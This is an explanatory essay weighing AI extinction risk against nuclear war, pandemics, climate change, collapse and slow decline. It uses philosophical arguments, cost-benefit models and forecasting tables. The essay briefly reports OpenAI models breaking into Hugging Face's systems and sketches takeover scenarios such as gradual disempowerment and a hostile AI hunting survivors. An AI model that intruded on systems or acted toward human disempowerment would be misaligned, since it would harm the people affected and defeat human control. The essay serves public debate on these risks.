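# Whether AI doom should take priority over other collapse risks in public debate

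## What is being compared, and what giving a risk priority means

Different people regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, failing institutions and slow cultural or demographic decline as the gravest threat to civilisation. They compete for limited public attention, money and lawmakers' time, whether they want to or not. The argument over AI centres on what writers call doom, in which AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. Some researchers hold that preventing doom should come before other work on large disasters. Critics answer that doom is too unlikely or too vague to deserve priority, or that talking about it draws attention away from harm already under way.

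### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported his charge that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's comparison with other human activities: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

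Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon in a reply the same night. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The figure was a personal estimate, and his three-sentence post included no calculation that a reader could check.

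Neither man was saying anything new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar resignations or mass statements since 2023. But Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that a public already hostile to data centres was more willing to listen. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

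Press coverage of AI had been growing more negative before the post. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) summarises a study by the media-measurement firm CARMA of 3,481 articles from July to September 2026. Journalists framed AI as a risk or harm in 41% of the coverage, up from 28% in 2025, and in September expressions of fear overtook expressions of excitement, 38% to 32%. Some of the change dates from July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The study measures the tone of writing about AI, so it doesn't show whether AI took space from other subjects.

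There were two kinds of response to the warnings. Some people welcomed them as overdue. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Axios' editors conceded that nobody could validate the warnings, but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does.

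The other reply was to ask why people were focusing on this danger rather than another. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes a gathering shortly after deadly floods in Nepal, where several guests huddled around a phone showing a meme about the 10% figure. She complains that an imagined disaster had drawn attention away from climate disaster, which was already killing people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a fixation on the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse. The science writer Philip Ball made a similar charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Prideaux compares AI with a different threat, while Marcus and Ball compare one AI problem with others, so evidence for one complaint may not support the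 other.

### Five kinds of bad outcome

The odds that circulated that week referred to several different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable. Hubinger meant the death of every human. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. It presents the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg presents the same figure as a chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Five terms help to distinguish these outcomes.

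- Extinction means that no human beings are left.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a loss of humanity's long-term prospects that can never be made good.
- A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of the world's people but need not be permanent. Authors set the bar anywhere from about ten million deaths to a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, clears the lower bar easily and misses the higher one.
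- Civilisational collapse is the loss, across much of the world, of the state, economic and technical systems that support present populations. Recovery may or may not follow.
- Slow decline is a fall over generations in numbers, competence or the quality of institutions, with no single event that anyone could point to as the disaster. One proposed cause is cultural drift, the economist Robin Hanson's name for change in a society's norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive.

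Three invented cases show where these terms part company.

| Case | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Collapse | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that 1% of people survive | No | Only if the survivors' descendants never recover | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| World tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow | No | Yes | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Population that halves every two generations | Only if the trend never stops | Only if nothing can reverse it | No | Possibly, at a late stage | Yes |

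If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of today's population, about 83 million people would survive, roughly as many as live in Germany, spread across a devastated planet. It would be by far the worst event in human history. Whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors' descendants managed over the following centuries, which nobody alive at the time could know.

The tyranny is the opposite case. It need not kill unusual numbers of people, and the state and the economy may work well. It is still an existential catastrophe if it permanently closes off every better future, so a worse outcome does not always include the milder ones. The loss must be permanent, because a regime that falls after a thousand years has not destroyed humanity's prospects, however many lives it has ruined. Such a tyranny is AI doom by definition if the machines themselves rule, though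 someone who expected them to rule kindly might deny that humanity's prospects were lost. It is not AI doom if a handful of people rule permanently with the help of obedient machines, because humans still control the future.

If a population halves in two generations, each generation is about 71% the size of the one before, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly a half. That corresponds to a birth rate of about 1.5 children per woman, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. If a generation is 30 years, the world would fall from 8.3 billion people to 83 million in about 400 years, and to one person in about 2,000. The slow decline therefore reaches the same population as the nuclear case, but without violent deaths and with some thirteen generations in which to change course. This calculation assumes a constant birth rate and is not a forecast.

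AI doom could also happen slowly. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over the work that economies, states and cultures depend on. This process would look like slow decline for most of its course and end as AI doom, without any single decisive defeat. Conversely, a terrorist's virus designed with AI's help might kill a tenth of humanity and still fall short of doom as defined above, although Axios' reporters list such weapons among the things people mean by the word.

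### Priority in attention, in money and in policy

Giving a risk priority means giving it a larger share of a limited resource. The resources here are money, public attention and political effort, and a risk can deserve a large share of one and a small share of another. Astronomers have mapped the orbits of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which took money and patience but very little public debate. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, artificial microbes made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. That halt would take rules and agreement between governments and laboratories, but hardly any money.

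Attention shifted in September 2026, but the shift is harder to interpret than it seems. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, yet Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The 73% figure doesn't show where people rank that threat, because a person can be concerned about many things at once. A Chapman University survey did compare fears, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. But those harms fall far short of extinction. Worry about AI ending humanity has also grown unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with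 this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Money is distributed differently from public attention. Marcus guesses that people worried about AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, most of which must have been raised before Coxon's post. Policy effort means laws, treaties, inspections and officials' working hours. Sanders's proposals would require little public money but a lot of legislative time. What should lead public debate is primarily a question about attention, and an argument that the next million dollars would do the most good in AI safety does not answer it. More publicity might help AI safety work, have no effect on it, or make it a partisan issue.

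### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI should be a priority may mean any of three things. The listing claim is that AI belongs among the handful of dangers that governments and the public take seriously. The largest-share claim is that AI should get more effort than any other single danger. The absolute-priority claim is that other dangers should get effort only after AI has received all the effort that would be useful.

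Suppose a government has 100 units of effort to divide among the six threats named at the outset. Any sensible division that gives AI a real share satisfies the listing claim. Giving AI 25 units and each of the other five 15 satisfies the largest-share claim, although three quarters of the effort goes to threats other than AI. Absolute priority might leave the other five with nothing. Coxon's remark that no other human activity is as dangerous ranks dangers by size. It doesn't exactly match any of these claims, because a further argument is needed to get from the size of a danger to the share of effort it should receive.

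The best-known public statement on the subject makes only the listing claim. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence whose signatories included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The phrase "a global priority" allows for others, and "alongside" puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war. "Such as" leaves the list open, so a signatory could add climate change without contradiction. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the priority is one of attention, money or policy. This mild wording probably helped attract such a wide range of signatories, including professors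 who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further in the same press release. He recalled the world's cooperation against nuclear war and said that "the same level of effort" was needed for future AI. He was calling for parity with one other risk, which is more than a place on the list but less than the largest share. The signatories endorsed only the sentence, not Hendrycks's interpretation, so citing them as support for ranking AI above nuclear war misreads the text.

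### The case for AI first, in four premises

A full argument for putting AI first has to supply what the 2023 sentence leaves out. It needs four premises.

1. Stakes: an AI doom scenario would be worse than the outcomes that rival threats are likely to produce, because it would be permanent and most of theirs would not.
2. Likelihood: the chance of an AI doom scenario is high enough, compared with the chances of the rival disasters, that the difference in stakes still counts.
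3. Usefulness of extra effort: the next unit of attention, money or policy effort would do more good against AI doom than against any rival. This is a claim about marginal value. It depends on neglectedness, meaning how little people already spend on a problem relative to its size, and on tractability, meaning how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve.
4. No serious cost to other causes: giving AI more would not drain so much from other problems that the loss outweighs the gain.

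The usual way to combine them is to multiply. If L is the loss from a disaster, p is its probability, and r is the fraction of that probability that one more unit of effort would remove, then the expected good done by that unit is p × r × L. The first three premises concern L, p and r in turn, and the fourth concerns a downside to subtract from the result. Suppose two disasters would be equally bad. If one has a 10% chance of happening and a unit of effort removes a thousandth of that chance, the unit cuts the risk by one in ten thousand. If the other has a 1% chance and a unit of effort removes a hundredth of it, the cut is the same. These numbers are made up, but they show why Hubinger's estimate could be correct and still not settle where the effort should go. Some people reject this method because they refuse to let a small chance of an enormous loss govern what they do.

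How strong the premises must be depends on the claim. The listing claim holds if the stakes are very high, the chance is not negligible and some useful work is available. The largest-share claim requires comparing AI risk with every rival. Absolute priority requires the advantage in premise 3 to persist however much effort has already gone into AI risk, although later work on a problem usually achieves less than early work.

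Critics also dispute different premises. Marcus doubts that AI doom is likely, says that the safety work funded so far has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem, and thinks that the alarm has enriched the companies it was about. Prideaux objects to what other causes lose. Ball's later essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, makes an objection that isn't about any of the four premises. Ball says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities, because the AI industry has set the terms on which everyone else discusses its products. That objection could stand even if all four premises were true, since it is about who gets to draw up the comparison.

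## Whether extinction is worse in kind than a collapse people survive

The claim that AI doom has higher stakes than its rivals goes back to a comparison by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which of the two steps is bigger. He supposed that most people would choose the step from peace to the 99% war, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater".

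His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants might still live through the rest of that history.

Parfit thought that two groups with very different values would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would mourn the happiness that never came about. People who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would mourn the lost achievements, the best of which probably lie ahead. To agree with him, both groups must believe that the future would be good on the whole, and that its absence is a loss even though nobody would be around to suffer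 it.

### From a comparison to a rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same idea to argue that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being across all time, and is neutral about risk, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", a phrase that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. He later proposed a rule of thumb, called maxipok, that people acting on impartial concern for everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

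Maxipok gives absolute priority to reducing existential risk as a whole, with no special place for AI. Under this rule, taking one percentage point off the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone is worth as much as taking one point off the chance of AI doom.

Toby Ord, who studied under Parfit, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), where he puts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia in the same class as extinction. His case rests partly on the size of the future, but he also argues that each generation inherits the work of those before it and would betray them by letting that work end. Someone with no interest in the distant future could accept this second argument.

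Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the far future criticise Maxipok. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object that the principle assumes nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Forethought, the research group that published the essay, gives an example of how Maxipok can go wrong if that assumption is false. Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its full worth to 95%.

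The objection bears on the collapse risks that compete with AI for priority. If a change in values or institutions could make the whole future 5% worse, the loss would be as great as that from a five-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction, yet no one would call it an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes cultural change can have such lasting effects can therefore answer Parfit's argument from his own premises. But they have to show that the change would last, which is hard to show for any culture.

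### The chance of recovery

If only permanent losses count, the weight of a disaster is its probability multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Extinction has no recovery, so a 3% risk of extinction is a 3% risk of permanent loss. A 20% risk of collapse with an 85% chance of recovery carries the same risk of permanent loss, since 20% × 15% = 3%. These percentages are invented, but with them, the collapse risk matters more than the extinction risk if the chance of recovery is below 85%, and less if it is above.

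The result depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If that chance is 99%, a 20% risk of collapse carries a 0.2% risk of permanent loss, a fifteenth of a 3% extinction risk. If it is 70%, the risk of permanent loss is 6%, double the extinction risk. Someone who accepts Parfit's argument can therefore still put nuclear war ahead of AI if they think that nuclear war is much more likely than AI doom and that recovery is fairly doubtful.

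Very few people have studied how likely humanity is to recover from a collapse. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that Luisa Rodriguez, who now works there, may have spent the most time on the question. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would kill off the survivors within decades, and called the work "a first step". She is fairly optimistic, and explained why in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Two of her reasons are that catastrophes hit some regions much less than others and that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population.

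Scattered groups of survivors are hard to wipe out if their fates are independent. If 100 isolated groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, for example, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But the fates of real groups may not be independent. Soot from burning cities could ruin harvests on several continents in the same year, and a second war or plague could reach groups that survived the first. Independence would be an especially poor assumption if the threat were a hostile AI that could look for survivors.

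Survivors might also fail to recover. Growing from 300 people to today's 8.3 billion takes about 25 doublings, or roughly 1,700 years at 1% growth a year and about 17,000 at 0.1%, which is closer to the pace before industry. Even then, the descendants might be farmers with no prospect of anything else. Rodriguez explicitly set aside the chance of indefinite technological stagnation, so her optimism about survival doesn't establish the 85% in the example. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill is also hopeful about recovery, but he warns that people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach, and a society trying to industrialise for the second time might struggle without it.

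History offers little evidence about whether civilisation would recover from a global collapse. Past collapses were regional, and survivors could usually relearn what they had lost from functioning societies nearby. No worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no record of how often one recovers. Estimates of 70% and 99% for the chance of recovery are both reasonable, but the first implies a 30% chance of never recovering and the second a 1% chance, which changes the comparison with extinction thirtyfold.

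Comparing "AI doom" with "nuclear war" is also somewhat unfair, because AI doom is permanent by definition, while people could recover from a nuclear war. A fair comparison would include AI disasters that fall short of doom and nuclear wars from which people never recover. AI might still be worse, because a system intelligent enough to defeat humanity could also act to prevent survivors from recovering, and nuclear weapons can't. But that is a claim about how an AI disaster would unfold, and it can't be established by defining AI doom as permanent.

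### If the danger returns every century

Parfit's billion years are available only if humanity avoids every other fatal disaster along the way. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

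v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, about what many worried people estimate for this one, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 such centuries.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. Multiply the two and r cancels:

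f × r × v/r = fv.

So halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Removing it entirely is worth one century, which is a lot but far less than a billion years. If the effort removes a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed fraction, the gain is larger when the background risk is lower, because something else is then less likely to destroy what survives.

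This result is awkward for people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is worth almost any sacrifice. Thorstad considers several ways to reconcile the two beliefs. If value grows linearly from century to century, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth four and a half centuries. Even an action that somehow cut the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

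The model also shrinks the gap between extinction and collapse. With r at 20%, extinction destroys v/r, or five centuries' worth of value. A collapse that ruined one century and was followed by full recovery would destroy about one century's worth. Extinction is therefore about five times worse, which is a difference of degree. A 20% risk of such a collapse (a loss of 0.2v) slightly outweighs a 3% risk of extinction (0.15v), even if recovery is certain.

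Defenders of Parfit's conclusion can reasonably reply that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a time of perils, in which a species acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to handle that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls and stays low. Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives his values, measured in centuries like the present one, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the perils is 20% a century.

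| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad illustrates the right-hand column with an example. Someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend, and is likely to live long if they survive, should spend heavily on surviving it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would be wiser to enjoy the time.

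Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough for the risk to fall that far. Thorstad answers that the foreseeable gains are too small. If the world's nations became so united that each cared about everyone, a country with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect. It would then have at most twenty times the reason to reduce existential risk, but the argument depends on a much bigger change.

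The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes a different mechanism, in which societies value extra consumption less and safety more as they get richer, so they should eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but doubts that it fits, because in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. And countries tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everybody.

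Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that dealing with one risk at a time won't be enough and looks to settlement beyond the Earth. That might protect humanity from asteroids and nuclear war, but less obviously from a hostile superintelligence, which could also travel through space.

Thorstad leaves aside the answer that matters most here, as too large for his paper. Perhaps AI itself will end the perils, because a well-behaved superintelligence could manage every other danger. If so, humanity has to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once, and the stakes at that point are as high as Parfit thought. But this is a lot to believe, because such a system would have to be reliable for thousands of centuries, and people would have to give it enough power to prevent wars and plagues without producing the permanent tyranny that Ord counts as a catastrophe.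 The strongest case for putting AI first therefore needs pessimism about whether AI will go well and optimism about what it will do if it does.

### Counting only people alive today

Many people reject Parfit's conclusion for the simpler reason that they don't think people who never exist have lost anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists this among several reasons philosophers have given for denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Others are that our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. The last reason applies to AI in a way it doesn't to asteroids, since AI might leave minds behind.

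Ordinary economics gives the far future almost no weight either. Government analysts discount later benefits at a fixed annual rate. At 3% a year, a benefit 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of the same benefit today, so Parfit's billion years add almost nothing to the total.

If only the lives of people alive today count, extinction is worse than a collapse people survive only in degree. A war that killed all 8.3 billion people would be about 1% worse than a war that killed 99% of them, or 8.2 billion. A count of deaths also leaves out any loss of control to AI that kills nobody, so the case against that outcome would need a separate argument about freedom or dignity.

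The remaining case for reducing the risk is still strong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made it briefly when explaining why he had agreed to advise an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although climate change had long been his "anxiety of choice". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is 8.3 billion × 0.001, which is right if he meant 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If he meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is 830,000. Even the smaller figure is a large number of lives, but both depend on mathematicians being able to achieve such a cut.

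In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than most authors use. Using Ord's estimates of the dangers, they put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade at about 1%, or ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

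1. The programme costs less than $400 billion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
3. American regulators value a statistical life, meaning one death avoided through small reductions in many people's risk, at $7 million or more. That makes the saving worth $1.27 trillion.
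4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the highest that regulators use, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Most of these inputs are cautious. With the regulators' central value for a life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs. The weak point is step 1, the assumed cut of 0.1 points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious inputs, the programme's costs exceed its benefits if the true cut is below about 0.06 points.

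The items Shulman and Thornley list in the budget behind the $400 billion add up to about $320 billion. Some $300 billion of that would go on measures against biological threats, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, as would nuclear risk. AI's share is therefore about 3%, which complicates any use of the calculation to argue for spending on AI first. The small share doesn't mean AI is a small danger, since there may be fewer useful things to buy.

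In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP, through lower economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP annually.

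The 5% is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole 1% risk, and it depends on whether the spending works. Jones therefore modelled a range of risks and degrees of effectiveness. In most of the cases he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations were given no value. The results vary widely. Klement's *Preventing the terminator scenario* reports one case in which the best level is 5.9% of GDP because spending removes only a fifth of the risk, and another in which it is 29.5% because future generations count.

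Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner go further with a related model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In it, a benevolent planner can give up a share of the world's consumption every year, forever, to guarantee that AI brings abundance and not doom. Even with the low odds of doom that Growiec and Prettner attribute to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10%. But no one can offer that guarantee. The finding shows how much safety would be worth, not what the next billion dollars of safety research would achieve.

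All these sums depend heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, recalls that the judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 and called the figure very conservative. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, about a hundredth of the value Jones uses. At Posner's figure, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth less than $1,000 a person, and most of Jones's 5% would disappear.

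The calculations still show that a person with no interest in distant generations has good reason to want more spent on preventing disasters that could kill billions, and that AI belongs among those disasters if its risk is anywhere near 1%. They don't show that AI should come first. If future generations aren't counted, a death from AI matters as much as a death from smallpox or famine, and the order of priority depends on how likely each disaster is and how much can be done about it.

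### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Shulman and Thornley prefer the present-lives argument partly because they think Parfit's argument would justify too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people alive now is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Governments would be justified in cutting pensions and medical care to pay scientists large salaries to abandon slightly risky research, or to build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would remove any government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley add that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

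This reflects a general problem that philosophers call fanaticism. If the Earth supports today's population for a billion years and people live for 80 years each, about 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) people are still to come. An action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction then saves 100,000 lives in expectation. By that reckoning, a donor should choose it over a hospital that will certainly save 1,000 people. Most people find this absurd, especially because nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from no chance at all.

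One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose that 10,000 mathematicians could together achieve the cut of 0.1 percentage points that Gowers hoped for. Each would contribute only one part in ten million, so if they all followed this rule, none would take part, and over eight million expected lives would be lost. Another response is to limit how much good additional happy lives can add up to. Parfit found a flaw in views of this sort. If the value of good lives is capped but the badness of suffering is not, a large enough population must be bad on the whole, even if nearly everyone in it thrives.

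Whether the problem affects AI depends on which probability is small. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% isn't tiny, and nobody needs an exotic theory to worry about a 10% chance of death. One donation, law or researcher, however, would change that chance only slightly. The same is true of a single vote or a donation to flood defences, and people don't usually consider voting fanatical.

The worry becomes serious when an argument rests entirely on the size of the future. A campaigner who thinks that falling birth rates have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing permanent stagnation can multiply that chance by 10¹⁷ future lives and claim that a hundred million lives are at stake. A campaigner against failing institutions can do the same. The same vast future is on both sides of every such comparison, so it cancels out, and the ranking depends on differences between probabilities far too small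 for anyone to measure.

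## How likely the different catastrophes are, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The chances of the larger dangers are easier to estimate than one-in-a-billion chances, though perhaps not by as much as the published figures suggest. Two of the most quoted sets of estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*, which cover the century to 2120, and the results of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. Both are now dated, since Ord wrote in 2020 and the tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. But people still rely on them. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a Lancet commission on threats to health reused the tournament's figures in October 2026.

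The tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters' median answers, taken from an analysis of the AI results published by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

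| Danger | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters (2022): extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters (2022): a tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No forecast | No forecast |
| Any cause | 17% | 1% | 9% |

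Ord's estimates can be expected to be somewhat higher than those in the next column, because they cover twenty more years and include permanent collapses and tyrannies. The pandemic forecasts come from a quick survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that months of discussion about engineered pathogens would spread dangerous ideas.

The experts gave higher estimates. AI specialists put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of it causing extinction at 3%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the experts' median estimates for the same two outcomes from nuclear weapons as 8% and 0.55%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their medians for all causes together as 20% and 6%.

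### Nuclear war and AI change places

The superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI about five times as likely to kill everyone. These answers are consistent. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives roughly a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction, and roughly an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe does. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the medians come from separate questions. Some forecasters feared an AI that would keep improving itself and need to succeed only once, whereas a nuclear war ends when the combatants stop firing.

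Which danger is greater therefore depends on what is being counted. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a fraction x of humanity, whatever its cause. On the superforecasters' numbers, the expected share of humanity killed is

nuclear war: 3.93% × x + 0.07%

AI: 1.75% × x + 0.38%

If nuclear catastrophes kill more than about 14% of the world's population on average, nuclear war is a greater danger than AI to people alive today. If they kill less, AI is the greater danger. One group of climate modellers estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, which would make nuclear war by far the greater danger. Another group expects far less soot and a milder outcome.

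Someone who counts only permanent losses can use the same calculation, with x as the chance that the survivors never recover. Anyone as hopeful about recovery as Rodriguez would then probably put AI first. So the same forecasts can support either order, which a single ranking of "the biggest risks" hides.

The experts gave AI the highest probability at both thresholds. But that ranking compares AI specialists' estimates for AI with nuclear specialists' estimates for nuclear war, and people may overrate the danger they study. The tournament's questions also don't cover an AI takeover that kills nobody.

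### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, which kept the threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, which the institute published in September 2026, adds the median forecast of four leading AI models.

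| Chance that a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI: human experts | 2% | 5% |
| Because of AI: experts, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | 1% | 2% |
| Because of AI: experts, if AI progress is rapid to 2030 | 5% | 10% |
| Because of AI: AI models | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause: human experts | 4.2% | 10% |
| From any cause: AI models | 8.5% | 19% |

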